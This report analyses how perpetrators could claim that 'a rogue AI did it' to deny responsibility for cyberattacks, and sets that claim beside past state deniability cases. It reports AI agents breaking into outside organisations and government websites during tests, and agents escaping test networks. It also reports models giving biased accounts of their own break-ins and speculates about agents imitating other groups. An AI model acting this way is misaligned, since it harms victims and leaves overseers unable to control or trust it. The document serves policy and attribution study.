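# Blaming rogue AI: how perpetrators and victims could use the explanation that an AI acted on its own

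## What is the "rogue AI did it" explanation, and who could use it?

The "rogue AI did it" explanation is the claim, made after a cyberattack or other cross-border harm, that an AI system caused the damage without being told to. In a hypothetical case, the control system of a large container port fails one night and the cranes drop their loads, killing two dockworkers. Investigators find an AI agent inside the port's network and trace some of its traffic to a neighbouring country, whose government has been quarrelling with the government of the port's country for months. The neighbour's foreign ministry responds that nobody ordered an attack.

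An AI agent is a program in which an AI model pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a command line with little human supervision. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and sets its task, and the sponsor is the state or group the operator acts for. For example, a military cyber unit works for its own state, while a criminal gang may work for itself or secretly for an intelligence service. In this report, a rogue AI is an AI system that causes harm its operator did not order and would not have approved.

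A directed attack, the opposite of a rogue AI's act, is one that a human ordered, even if an AI carried out most of it. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that a China-linked group had used Claude for espionage with minimal human input. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* cites the case as an early example of AI deployed expressly for attack. Humans still directed the attack. According to *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by the security company Irregular, they chose the objectives and rough limits, while the model scouted the networks, exploited weaknesses, moved from machine to machine and collected data.

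### The three layers of attribution

Attribution means working out, and sometimes announcing, who is responsible for an attack. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, the security scholar Herbert Lin distinguishes between identifying the machine that carried out an intrusion, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. In his invented example, the traffic in an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from a computer in Arkansas. That computer belongs to Karen, who is 84 and knows nothing about the attack. George, a Chinese citizen in Greece, has taken over her machine. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose boss, Sergey, recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service. The friend complained about some activity at the San Francisco site, and neither man mentioned hacking.

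Investigators with good logs might get from San Francisco to Arkansas and then to Greece. No log will tell them what the dinner meant.

If an AI agent takes George's place, the layers become which system acted, who operated it, and who ordered or sponsored the act. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinctions for autonomous cyber weapons and add that a finding at one level does not settle another. They apply this to NotPetya, a destructive worm that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries in 2017. They treat the technical question as resolved, because a 2020 US indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers matched the code and infrastructure to earlier Russian operations. Yet no public document shows who authorised the worm to spread on its own beyond Ukraine.

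Each layer needs its own kind of evidence. A victim can usually see what an agent did, but *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the victim has no direct way to connect that behaviour to the operator responsible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped control, argues that investigators can at first trace an agent's origins through the laboratory that built it and the setting in which it ran, but that this becomes harder once the agent has acquired its own servers. Identifying who ordered the act depends least on technical traces. Political tensions, motives and a trail of money or stolen data would remain even if AI did most of the work, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025).

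The rogue AI explanation relies on the difference between these findings. A government that uses it usually concedes which system acted, or at least that an AI system did, but disputes that anyone gave the order. In the port case, the foreign ministry doesn't need to dispute the forensic report, because the report could be right about every server and line of code without disproving the ministry's answer.

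This matters because different responses require different findings. To stop an attack in progress, the port's engineers need to know which machines to block. To prosecute, the police need to identify a person. To impose sanctions on the neighbouring state, or to strike back at it, the port's government needs to link the attack to that state. Evidence of a link to a state can also rule out a response. A US presidential memorandum of August 2026 set up a programme for authorised companies to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. According to Just Security, American intelligence agencies must show that a group is connected to a foreign government; otherwise the group becomes a permissible target.

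The explanation also means investigators may have to argue about whether an incident was foul play or an accident, which they rarely have to do with ordinary hacking. Lin notes that attribution usually starts after someone has decided it was foul play. In his example, an office worker's spreadsheet disappears, and network records show that his supervisor's computer deleted it. The supervisor may have done so unknowingly, or an intruder may have worked through her machine. When the hacker is human, a break-in is normally enough to show bad intent, because people do not steal passwords and cross three networks by mistake. But an AI agent can do this while pursuing a harmless task, so the skill and persistence of an attack are weaker evidence than they used to be of what any human wanted.

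Even an honest operator may struggle to explain why its system acted. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of recent incidents, separates confidence that an agent performed the actions from confidence about the cause. Anthropic's disclosures illustrate the difference. In July 2026 the company said its models' break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' fit with what their makers want. It relied partly on the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that this reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion. Anthropic never changed its view of which systems had acted.

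### What each version of the claim admits

The explanation has two versions, which commit the speaker to very different things. An own-system claim is "our AI did this, but we did not order it". An unknown-system claim is "some AI did this, and it is not ours". Both differ from "our AI made an error while carrying out our order", which sounds similar but concedes the most important point, that the speaker gave an order.

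| Statement | Whose system was it? | Did the speaker order an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Own-system claim | The speaker's | No |
| Unknown-system claim | Someone else's, or nobody knows | No |
| Error under orders | The speaker's | Yes, but not all of the damage |

A government that makes an own-system claim admits that it built or ran the agent but denies intent. The admission invites requests for logs, compensation and an explanation of how the agent escaped. If a military unit operated the agent, the admission may be enough to make the state legally responsible, whatever the unit intended. The government can admit less by saying that the agent belonged to a private company on its territory. It then concedes that the agent came from its country, but not that the state was involved.

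A speaker who makes an unknown-system claim concedes almost nothing. Investigators have already found an agent, so they learn nothing new when the speaker agrees that an AI was involved. The speaker also names no other culprit whom they could question and clear. However, any later evidence that the speaker owned the system refutes the claim, whereas an own-system claim survives that evidence because the speaker has already admitted ownership.

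Error under orders is the least attractive of the three to a guilty state. If Russia had said that the NotPetya worm was meant for Ukraine and spread further by mistake, it would have excused some of the damage in other countries but admitted to the attack on Ukraine.

An error is harder to distinguish from an act that nobody ordered when an AI agent is involved than when a worm is, because people often give agents broad instructions. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a useful test in its draft treaty wording. A state that authorises an autonomous cyber weapon would be responsible for whatever the weapon does within the limits of that authorisation, even if no human picked the individual target. To avoid responsibility, the state would have to show both that it had kept the weapon under adequate human control and that the harm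 came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits.

In the port case, the test depends on what the operator told the agent. If the instruction was to disrupt the port's trade for a month, then stopping the cranes was a directed attack, even if nobody had thought of cranes. If the instruction was to copy shipping records and touch nothing else, the operator ordered an intrusion but not the deaths, and would have to admit to the spying to give an honest account. If the instruction was to solve a puzzle on a sealed test network, nobody ordered any of it. The order may also be months old by the time the cranes fall. Malik and colleagues observe that such a delay lets a commander deny knowing what the system specifically did. That denial might be true if the order was vague enough.

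### Deniability, escalation and saving face

People wanted to be able to deny their operations long before AI existed. Plausible deniability means arranging an act so that its sponsor can deny it and nobody can easily disprove the denial. The US State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions* quotes an early official version from a National Security Council directive of June 1948, which defined covert operations as ones planned so that American responsibility would not be evident and the government could "plausibly disclaim" them if they came to light. States have long used proxies (people or groups outside the state that act for it) and front groups (invented or borrowed identities, often posing as activists) for the same purpose.

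Hiding the evidence of a covert action may not be enough. Joseph and Malis (2025) argue that an audience that expects the evidence to stay hidden will draw its own conclusions from the result. The government then needs a cover story, which offers another cause for what everyone can see. Their ideal cover story is a public action by the government itself. A rogue AI does not fit that exactly, but it also offers another cause. If the neighbour merely denies attacking the port, people will ask who else would have wanted to. Blaming a malfunctioning machine answers that question without needing another enemy.

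A denial also doesn't have to convince anyone. The Chicago Policy Review's *Misperceptions of Covert Action* summarises work by the historians Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich, who found that the Cold War powers often knew about each other's "secret" operations. They call this implausible deniability. Here the term means a denial that few believe but that still serves a purpose, such as giving the other side a reason not to respond.

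A face-saving explanation lets a government avoid retaliating without appearing weak. The port's government might want one partly to avoid escalation, a step-by-step increase in the severity of a conflict. The government could expel diplomats, the neighbour could seize a ship, someone could disable a power station, and both countries could end up in a fight that neither had planned. Voters may expect revenge for an attack, but they are less likely to expect it for a malfunction, especially if the neighbour apologises and pays.

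### Who could use the explanation

If the neighbour's cyber unit did order the agent to stop the cranes, the foreign ministry is lying and has to hide the order, which may have been one sentence typed to the agent.

Now suppose that a research institute was testing the agent on a simulated port and the agent found a way out to a real one. The ministry issues the same statement, and this time it is true. The institute may still be at fault for building a poor test network or ignoring warnings. But it is innocent of what the port's government suspects, and no wording of the statement could prove that.

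The port's government may be deceived by a false story. It will then probably stop looking for whoever gave the order and be no better prepared when the neighbour tries again. Or it may doubt the story but accept it anyway, because it does not want a confrontation or cannot prove its suspicions in public. These cases look the same from outside, since in both the port's government and its neighbour announce a regrettable malfunction. They differ in what the port's officials privately believe, and therefore in whether those officials quietly keep investigating and strengthening their defences.

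An operator may also be telling the truth when it says its AI acted on its own, but the victim may refuse to believe it. This case may be the most dangerous, because the victim would be retaliating for an accident. Just Security raises a related worry that governments' own AI agents could get out of control while working against real targets and draw two states into direct military confrontation.

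The explanation can also be partly true. An operator may know that an agent is unreliable, release it near a rival's networks without ordering an attack, and welcome the resulting damage. The operator can truthfully say that nobody ordered it, so this is not a directed attack. But the agent does not count as a rogue AI either, because the definition requires harm that the operator would not have approved, and this operator hoped for it.

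American lawyers have been discussing a milder form of the problem, in which nobody accuses the company of wanting the damage. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti, who compares an AI developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not meaning the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. A former federal prosecutor told Tucker that existing laws could apply to a company that tests its agents recklessly. Others doubted that prosecutors could show the "knowing" or "intentional" conduct that hacking law requires. A hostile state that failed to contain its AI would deserve more suspicion, but its intention would be just as hard to document.

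### Why the excuse became believable in 2026

Before the summer of 2026, a government that blamed an AI acting alone would have had little precedent to cite. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that in earlier reports of AI hacking, people had explicitly told the AI to break into systems and had stayed involved to some degree. On July 21, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its models had gone rogue during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). In the law firm's reading, no malicious human was involved in this intrusion, and no human directed it step by step.

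Anthropic, Meta and Google then said that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. In September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also targeted government systems. Bacon (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*, named the Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Jones (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site*, reported that the Australian prime minister rebuked OpenAI for its slow response after an agent targeted an Australian government site.

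Companies made these claims about their own products. None came from a state suspected of an attack, and such a state using the excuse is still mostly an anticipated risk. But the companies have established that an AI can act on its own, and a foreign ministry can now cite them. In *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, Ciaran Martin (2026), a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complains that people keep conflating what malicious hackers can do with AI and what AI agents might do when their makers lose control of them. He is wary of a consultancy's slogan that "the model is now the attacker", and thinks the AI companies' own breathless reports have helped spread the idea.

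## How have states and criminals blamed proxies, front groups and disobedient subordinates?

Similar past excuses are the best guide to how well blaming a rogue AI might work for a state. States and criminal defendants have said that volunteers, unknown groups, disobedient officials or computer viruses acted alone, and in many cases evidence came out later. Some excuses protected the people who made them for years, while others failed within days.

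### Independent patriots

In January 2017, American intelligence agencies concluded that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the 2016 US presidential election. On June 1, he met the heads of international news agencies in St Petersburg and was asked whether Russian hackers might interfere in Germany's election. "Hackers are free people. They are like artists," Putin replied, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. He said that artists get up in a good mood and paint, and that patriotic hackers might get up and join the fight against people who speak badly of Russia. "Theoretically it is possible," he said, according to The Irish Times' *Putin says ‘patriotic Russians’ may have staged cyber attacks*, and he suggested that someone could also make an attack look Russian when it was not. The Russian state news agency TASS quoted him as saying that Russia did none of this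 "at the state level".

Until then Putin had categorically denied any Russian involvement in the American case, as the Los Angeles Times (2017) noted. His new answer was harder to refute, because proof that the hackers were Russian would have disproved only the old denial. Like an unknown-system claim, the new answer also named no culprit whom anyone could question.

Later evidence pointed to the Russian military. Within a week, the news site The Intercept had published a secret US document suggesting that Russian military intelligence had tried to hack a supplier of American voting software, according to DW's *Vladimir Putin's 'freelance artists'* (2017). In July 2018 the US Justice Department charged twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with offences including hacking the Democratic Party and Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign "in their official capacities".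 One defendant headed the unit that broke into the Democrats' accounts and another commanded the unit that helped to publish the stolen documents, according to VOA (2018). Russia has not handed over any of the twelve, so no court has tested the charges.

Putin's denials did not persuade Congress. Less than two months after his remarks in St Petersburg, it passed new sanctions on Russia by 419 votes to 3 in the House and 98 to 2 in the Senate. But after meeting Putin in Vietnam in November 2017, President Donald Trump told reporters he believed that Putin meant what he said.

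At least some of Russia's patriotic hackers were real. When attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic in 2007, during a dispute with Russia over a Soviet war memorial, the only person an Estonian court convicted was a 20-year-old student living in Estonia. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) go too far when they write in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* that these hackers "were always a myth".

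A state can also recruit and direct real volunteers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges over two pro-Russian groups, CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn and NoName057(16). Prosecutors alleged that the GRU had founded, funded and directed the first. They said someone using the name "Cyber_1ce_Killer", which they associated with at least one GRU officer, had told its leaders what kinds of victims to attack. Yet the group at times had more than 100 members, including children. NoName's members included staff of a centre established by Russian presidential order in 2018. The group asked volunteers around the world to download its attack software, ranked them on a daily leaderboard and paid the best of them in cryptocurrency.

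A teenager near the top of that leaderboard, unlike the leaders who picked the targets, could truthfully say that nobody had ordered him to do anything. Victoria Dubranova, the Ukrainian defendant in both cases, pleaded not guilty.

### Front groups

Putin's patriotic hackers were hypothetical, so they were easy to doubt. A front group gives the public a named culprit with a motive, and it often claims the attack before anyone accuses the state.

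On the night of April 8, 2015, hackers took the French international broadcaster TV5Monde off the air. They put Islamic State slogans on its website and Facebook page and called themselves the Cyber Caliphate. Islamist gunmen had killed 17 people in and around Paris three months earlier, and hackers using the Cyber Caliphate name had since taken over social media accounts of the US military's Central Command. French ministers spoke of terrorists, and anti-terrorism prosecutors opened the investigation.

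By June, French investigators and the American security company FireEye were pointing to Russia instead. FireEye had noticed that the Cyber Caliphate's website shared a block of internet addresses with servers belonging to APT28, a hacking team that Western governments identify with the GRU. Britain listed the Cyber Caliphate among the GRU's aliases in October 2018, but the French government did not publicly blame the GRU until April 2025, ten years after the attack. The front group cannot explain most of that delay, because it misled investigators for about two months. Russia's motive for the attack is unclear.

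The front in the American election case was a single invented person. On June 14, 2016, the Democratic National Committee and its security contractor, CrowdStrike, announced that Russian government hackers had broken into the committee's network. The next day somebody calling himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed to have done it alone. He later said he was Romanian, but when a journalist from the technology site Motherboard asked him to write in Romanian, he did it badly. According to the 2018 indictment, GRU officers searched online for English phrases, including "worldwide known", a few hours before those phrases appeared in Guccifer 2.0's first post.

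Few specialists believed that Guccifer 2.0 was a lone Romanian hacker, but the story gave an alternative to people who wanted one. Trump's ally Roger Stone, for example, argued in an article that August that Guccifer 2.0 was the real hacker and that Clinton should stop blaming Russia. Embarrassment over the leaks led the committee's chair, Debbie Wasserman-Schultz, to resign, according to Illinois Public Media. The US government did not formally accuse Russia until October 7, a month before the vote.

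Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security has used the same method. In March 2026 a group called Handala claimed responsibility for an attack that wiped thousands of systems at Stryker, a US medical technology company. Handala presents itself as a pro-Palestinian activist group, but security researchers already widely regarded it as a cover for Iranian state hackers, according to SecurityWeek. Eight days after the claim, the Justice Department announced that it had seized four websites that it said the ministry had used. Investigators had linked the sites to one another through shared leak pages, Iranian internet addresses and the same pattern of destructive attacks followed by "faketivist" publication of stolen data.

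Two of the four sites belonged to an older persona that had claimed thefts from the Albanian government in July and September 2022. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran on September 7. The persona made its second claim about two days later, when it had little chance of fooling the Albanian government about who was responsible.

Handala was useful to Iran for more than hiding its role. The United States and Iran had been in open conflict since February 28, so there was little peace left to preserve by hiding it. But an anonymous group can also make threats that a ministry would find awkward to make in its own name. Handala published the names and personal details of about 190 people connected with the Israeli military or government, and someone used its email account to send death threats to Iranian dissidents and journalists. The National (2026) reported that after the seizures,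 Handala announced on Telegram that it was more than a set of websites and emerged from each attack "stronger and more steadfast".

### Disobedient subordinates

On October 2, 2018, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi inside the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. Saudi officials first said he had left the building alive. But Turkish officials had recordings from inside the consulate and described them to the press. On October 20 Saudi Arabia announced that Khashoggi had died in a fistfight. A day later the foreign minister, Adel al-Jubeir, told Fox News that the killing was a "rogue operation" by people who had exceeded their authority, and that the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, had not known about it. Within the week the Saudi public prosecutor conceded that the killers had planned it.

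This older excuse is the most similar to a claim that one's own AI acted on its own, because the Saudi government admitted that the killers worked for it. The admission meant that it had to produce culprits. The king dismissed the deputy intelligence chief and Saud al-Qahtani, a close adviser to the crown prince. A Saudi court convicted eight people after a largely secret trial in which al-Qahtani was not a defendant.

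Political scientists also draw the distinction that the Saudis were relying on. Poznansky (2022), in *Revisiting plausible deniability*, describes two main kinds of deniability, one in which a state denies any role in an operation and another in which a leader escapes blame for something the state plainly did. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, find the same split in older writing on covert action, where some authors saw deniability as a way for senior officials to deny personal knowledge and punish "rogue elephants" after an operation was exposed.

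Trump had raised the possibility in public before the Saudis did. On October 15, after a phone call with King Salman and while Saudi Arabia still denied any part in Khashoggi's disappearance, he told reporters that it sounded as if "rogue killers" might be responsible. In November, American newspapers reported that the CIA believed the crown prince had ordered the killing. Trump responded that perhaps the prince had known about it and "maybe he didn't", and that the United States would remain Saudi Arabia's partner either way. His administration imposed sanctions on 17 Saudis, but not on the crown prince.

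In an intelligence assessment that the Biden administration published in February 2021, American analysts judged that the crown prince had approved an operation to capture or kill Khashoggi. They based this on his control of decision-making in the kingdom, the involvement of a key adviser and members of his protective detail, and his support for violence against dissidents abroad. They did not publish an order or an intercepted call. They thought it highly unlikely that Saudi officials would have mounted such an operation without his authorisation, which counted against the claim that his subordinates had disobeyed him.

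Saudi Arabia rejected the assessment. The Biden administration restricted visas for 76 Saudis but did not punish the crown prince. In November 2025 Trump received him at the White House and told reporters that the crown prince "knew nothing about it".

Trump's statement of November 2018 also mentioned arms sales, oil and Saudi Arabia's usefulness against Iran, and those interests might have protected the crown prince even if his government had offered no excuse. The claim of a "rogue operation" at least gave American officials a way to punish somebody and describe the punishment as accountability.

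### Defendants who blamed software

In September 2001 a flood of internet traffic crippled computers at the Port of Houston. Investigators traced it to the home of Aaron Caffrey, a teenager in Dorset, England. Prosecutors argued that he had been trying to knock another chat-room user offline after a quarrel and had hit the port's server by accident. They had found the attack program on his computer with his first name in the code.

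Caffrey accepted that the attack had come from his computer but said that someone else had been controlling it through a Trojan horse, a malicious program that poses as something harmless and can let an intruder operate a computer remotely. The prosecution's expert examined the computer and found no trace of one. Caffrey replied that the program could have deleted itself, which the expert considered implausible because the deletion should also have left traces. In October 2003 a jury at Southwark Crown Court in London acquitted him.

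Caffrey's acquittal does not establish that there was a Trojan. He did not need to prove that there was one, because English prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Failing to find a Trojan is weaker evidence against its existence if the program might have erased itself, and jurors without technical training had to decide how much weaker.

Other defendants had better evidence that malware was to blame. Earlier in 2003 an English court cleared Julian Green of possessing indecent images of children after an expert found 11 Trojans on his computer. In 2008 prosecutors in Massachusetts dropped a similar charge against Michael Fiola, a state employee, when forensic examiners concluded that malware on his work laptop had probably downloaded the images. Fiola had already lost his job, and a court that dismissed every malware claim because of Caffrey's case would have convicted him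 as well.

Prosecutors therefore had to find ways to check the story. Brenner, Carrier and Henninger (2004), in *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases*, advised them to show how much the defendant knew about computers and to have an examiner search for malware that could support the defence. Examiners also learned to copy a computer's memory before switching it off, because some malicious programs are never written to the disk. If they find a Trojan, they can run it on a test machine to see whether it could have done what the defendant claims, since a program that only records keystrokes, for example, could not have attacked a port. They can also look for signs that a person was involved, such as messages boasting about the attack or a visit to the defendant's own email account in the same few minutes.

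All of this works because the police have the defendant's computer, but a government that suspects a foreign ministry can usually examine only its own end of the connection.

### How a denial can work when nobody believes it

The jurors who acquitted Caffrey must at least have thought his story might be true, but the Saudi story could serve its purpose even if nobody thought so. Cormac and Aldrich explain why by separating two questions that most definitions of covert action treat as one: whether others can see who was responsible, and whether the government acknowledges it. British officials made a similar distinction in 1964. They called an operation "untraceable" if outsiders would at best not suspect Britain and at worst be unable to prove its involvement. They called it "deniable" if there was respectable evidence against Britain but ministers still thought it politically feasible to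 deny the charge in Parliament or at the United Nations.

An operation of the second kind can be useful because its target knows who is behind it. The sponsor can threaten the target or show resolve without issuing a public challenge that the target would have to answer. President Nasser of Egypt knew enough about Britain's secret operation against Egyptian interests in Yemen to send the operation's leaders a Christmas card. Cold War rivals often kept quiet about what they knew because going public would have put them under pressure to escalate. Cormac and Aldrich see the same habit in Moscow's reluctance to acknowledge the dozens of Russians who died fighting US-backed forces in Syria in February 2018, which helped defuse a crisis.

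Denial can also slow an alliance such as NATO, which needs its members to agree before it acts. Any member that would rather do nothing can point out that the sponsor hasn't admitted responsibility. The authors also warn that ambiguous operations breed rumours that the sponsor can't control, and that over time these may make conflict more likely.

Their evidence comes from historical cases, so it can't show what would have happened if the same government had confessed. An experiment by Sukin and Hedgecock gets closer to that comparison. They asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to read about an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among American soldiers and local civilians, and then to choose a response. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no stated sponsor, and it used either weapons or a cyberattack.

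When the Iranian army was the attacker, 27% of the cadets wanted a physical strike on Iran. When the attacker was an Iranian-sponsored group, only 7% did, even though 71% of the cadets who read that version considered the group's ties to Iran strong. Most of them knew Iran was to blame but chose a different target. One cadet explained that "we cannot necessarily prove this" and that the United States would appear to be in the wrong.

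However, the cadets chose a response harsher in kind than the original attack more often after attacks by insurgents (27.5% of the time) than after attacks by the Iranian army (13.5%). Part of this gap comes from the design, because cadets who read about an attack by a regular army had fewer harsher options to choose from. Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but keep it milder. A sponsor's proxy will therefore probably suffer, while the sponsor's own territory is safer. The scenario did not include any denial from Iran, so the experiment measured the effect of acting through someone else, which may differ from the effect of making an excuse. The experiment also involved only one country and one group of American cadets.

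Of the older excuses, the theory fits the Khashoggi case best. American intelligence agencies rejected the Saudi account, but the crown prince kept his position and his alliance with the United States. The theory also fits Handala, which went on threatening people after experts had identified its sponsor. It does not fit the Cyber Caliphate, whose Islamist disguise was useful only while investigators took it seriously, or Caffrey, who would have been convicted if the jury had fully disbelieved him. It partly fits Putin's remarks about patriotic hackers, which may have helped Trump avoid a quarrel but did not stop Congress from voting for sanctions.

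### Whether proxies still pay

The political scientist Justin Canfil is more doubtful, arguing in *Outsourcing cyber power* (2022) that conflict by proxy in cyberspace may no longer be worthwhile. His earlier article, *Honing Cyber Attribution*, argues that a cyberattack is worthwhile for the attacker when it does the most damage at the least risk. It also warns investigators against inferring from an attack's sophistication whether a government or amateurs carried it out, since a government may have handed the job to outsiders.

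Outsiders may choose the wrong target, boast about the operation, or travel to a country that will extradite them. A sponsor can accept these risks if the victim blames only the outsiders. If the victim is going to blame the sponsor anyway, the sponsor would do better to use its own officers, who are more skilled and discreet.

Recent exposures give this argument some support. Lawfare's *Dumb and Dumber* summarises an American account that the GRU created CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn to deter anti-Russian rhetoric in a way that couldn't be attributed to it. Less than four years later, American prosecutors publicly described the group's funding and chain of command. Albania cut ties with Iran despite the activist persona, and the United States linked the Stryker claim to Iranian intelligence in about a week.

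But Russia still uses proxies. The London research institute Chatham House (2026) describes their use as extensive, and includes among them units that the intelligence services formally task, criminal groups that the state tolerates, and commercial companies. Russian officials may be making a mistake, but more probably proxies give them a benefit that better forensics cannot take away.

Using a proxy can protect a state from legal responsibility even when its sponsorship is widely known. Few rules of international law apply directly to non-state groups, and Chatham House notes that lawyers have described proxies' activities as falling within a "normative safe zone". The International Court of Justice set a demanding standard for holding sponsors responsible in 1986, when it ruled on Nicaragua's case against the United States over the Contra rebels. The court found that the United States had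 financed, trained and equipped the Contras, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

Private investigators also have trouble proving that a state directs a group. Google, Microsoft and the security company Recorded Future classify likely proxies by their targets, their timing, their tools and the servers they share with known state hackers. These signs can show that a group serves Russian interests long before anyone finds evidence that Russia gave it instructions. Chatham House observes that the companies avoid claiming that a state commands a particular group unless the evidence is overwhelming.

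Fronts are also cheap. The GRU allegedly supported CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn in part by paying for subscriptions to commercial attack services. Such an operation can be worth the money even if it deceives people only briefly. Canfil's argument is therefore stronger against an expensive proxy whose only purpose is concealment than against a cheap one that also spreads fear. It does not apply to Caffrey, who had no sponsor, and hardly applies to Khashoggi's killers, who worked for the Saudi state.

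### When the excuses worked

An excuse only has to last until the decision it is meant to influence has been made. In 2016 the stolen emails mattered until election day, so the GRU could tolerate prosecutors exposing Guccifer 2.0 two years later. Cormac and Aldrich argue that by the time a target state is ready to investigate or retaliate, the damage has usually happened. Saudi Arabia needed to get through the autumn of 2018, when companies were withdrawing from its investment conference and American senators were demanding punishment. The official American assessment came out more than two years later. Delay helps a state much less when it wants something permanent, such as normal relations with Albania.

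Whether an excuse worked also depended on who heard it. Trump wanted to keep his relationships with Putin and the Saudi royal family, and he accepted weak stories. Congress in 2017 and the Albanian government in 2022 had no such wish, and they rejected similar stories. Caffrey's jurors had no known reason to favour him, but the law required them to acquit if they were in doubt. That rule doesn't apply to governments deciding on sanctions, although some behave as if it does when they would rather not act.

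A story told to an unsympathetic audience has to be hard to disprove. Motherboard's journalist damaged Guccifer 2.0's story just by asking a few questions in Romanian. The Saudis gave up the claim that Khashoggi had left the consulate alive after Turkish recordings disproved it. They replaced it with a claim about what the crown prince had known and approved, which no recording made in Istanbul could settle.

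## What would a perpetrator gain by blaming an AI?

When Saudi Arabia blamed its own officers for killing Khashoggi, it had to put people on trial. A government that blames an AI agent can switch the agent off, apologise and promise better testing. It doesn't have to imprison anyone who might then reveal who gave the order.

### An AI compared with a human proxy

Human proxies remain a danger to their sponsors long after an operation, because prosecutors can offer an arrested hacker a shorter sentence for naming whoever paid him. Even an invented person needs someone to speak for him. Whoever played Guccifer 2.0, for example, had to answer a journalist in Romanian. An AI agent can't be arrested, extradited or offered a deal. Investigators who capture a copy of the model can question it, but its answers may be unreliable. Anthropic came to doubt its first explanation of its models' break-ins,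 which had relied partly on the models' answers.

A government that blamed an AI could decline to explain why the AI acted, because an operator may not know. A government that couldn't explain what its own soldiers had done would look incompetent or dishonest, but even honest AI companies have been surprised by their own systems. Tucker reported that OpenAI called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented", and a foreign ministry could use the same words.

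An AI also doesn't need a motive for disobeying. American analysts found it hard to believe that Saudi officials had acted without the crown prince's approval. Officials who disobey can lose their careers or their lives, but an AI agent doesn't face those risks. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get information they needed for a task. A ministry could say that its agent stopped a port's cranes while pursuing a similarly ordinary goal.

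However, using an AI can leave more evidence than using a human accomplice. Nobody recorded Sergey's dinner in Lin's example, but somebody has to give an agent its instructions, usually in writing, and the computers that run it may log every step. *Who Owns This Agent?* points out that agents are not inherently more anonymous than humans. They use many of the same accounts and networks, and leave many of the same traces.

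Different parties hold different pieces of the evidence. In the Hugging Face case, the victim was reconstructing the attack while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own test. The two companies identified the source only when their investigations connected.

A state that plans to blame an AI has good reason to run the agent on its own servers, where it could withhold or destroy the record of its order. If it rented a model from a foreign company, the company might have a copy. Unlike the AI, the company could then serve as a witness, as Anthropic did when it exposed the China-linked group that had used Claude for espionage.

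### Contractors, imitation and long silences

Some security researchers have tried to anticipate "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", AI systems that could run complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision. They expect that as more people obtain copies of these agents, victims will find it harder to connect any one agent to its operator. They think this deniability could encourage more attacks.

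They also suggest that such an agent could imitate another group. A team of Russian hackers that wants to pass as North Korean has to change its habits and maintain the change, which might be easier for an AI. The researchers think AI is very likely to be better than people at superficial imitation, such as using another group's language. They are less sure that an agent could copy a group's deeper methods, and they call the whole idea speculative.

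Imitation is useful for an unknown-system claim because it gives investigators someone else to suspect, but it doesn't help a government making an own-system claim, which has already said that the agent was its own.

Contractors could help with both kinds of claim. Many governments already hire them for cyber operations, partly for the extra deniability, and the researchers expect them to be among the first to use these agents. Contractors also tend to have more freedom and less supervision than an intelligence agency's own staff. For example, members of APT41, a hacking group that works under contract for the Chinese state, have attacked video game companies for their own profit. The researchers worry that a contractor like this might build an agent without adequate safeguards against losing control of it.

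A contractor's carelessness would be a real danger, but it would also be convenient for the ministry sponsoring the work, because people would more readily believe that a contractor known to be careless had an accident. The ministry could blame the contractor, and the contractor could blame the AI agent. An investigator would then have to disprove both claims to identify the person who gave the order.

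The wish for deniability may also make real accidents more likely. Every message between an operator and an agent inside someone else's network gives the victim a chance to trace the operator, so a state that wants to stay hidden has a reason to avoid contacting its agent. But an operator who never contacts the agent can't correct it. Suppose a state orders an agent to disable a rival's military network, and the agent goes on to shut down hospitals that the state wanted to spare. The state could truthfully say that it never ordered the attack on the hospitals, and might be tempted to deny ordering anything else the agent did, including the attack on the military network.

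These are forecasts, and none of them shows that a state has used the excuse.

### How much the culprit's identity changes the response

A perpetrator gains by blaming an AI only if the victim would treat a rogue AI differently from a hostile state. The best evidence that a victim would do so comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. The players took the roles of senior national security officials and had to agree on advice for the US president.

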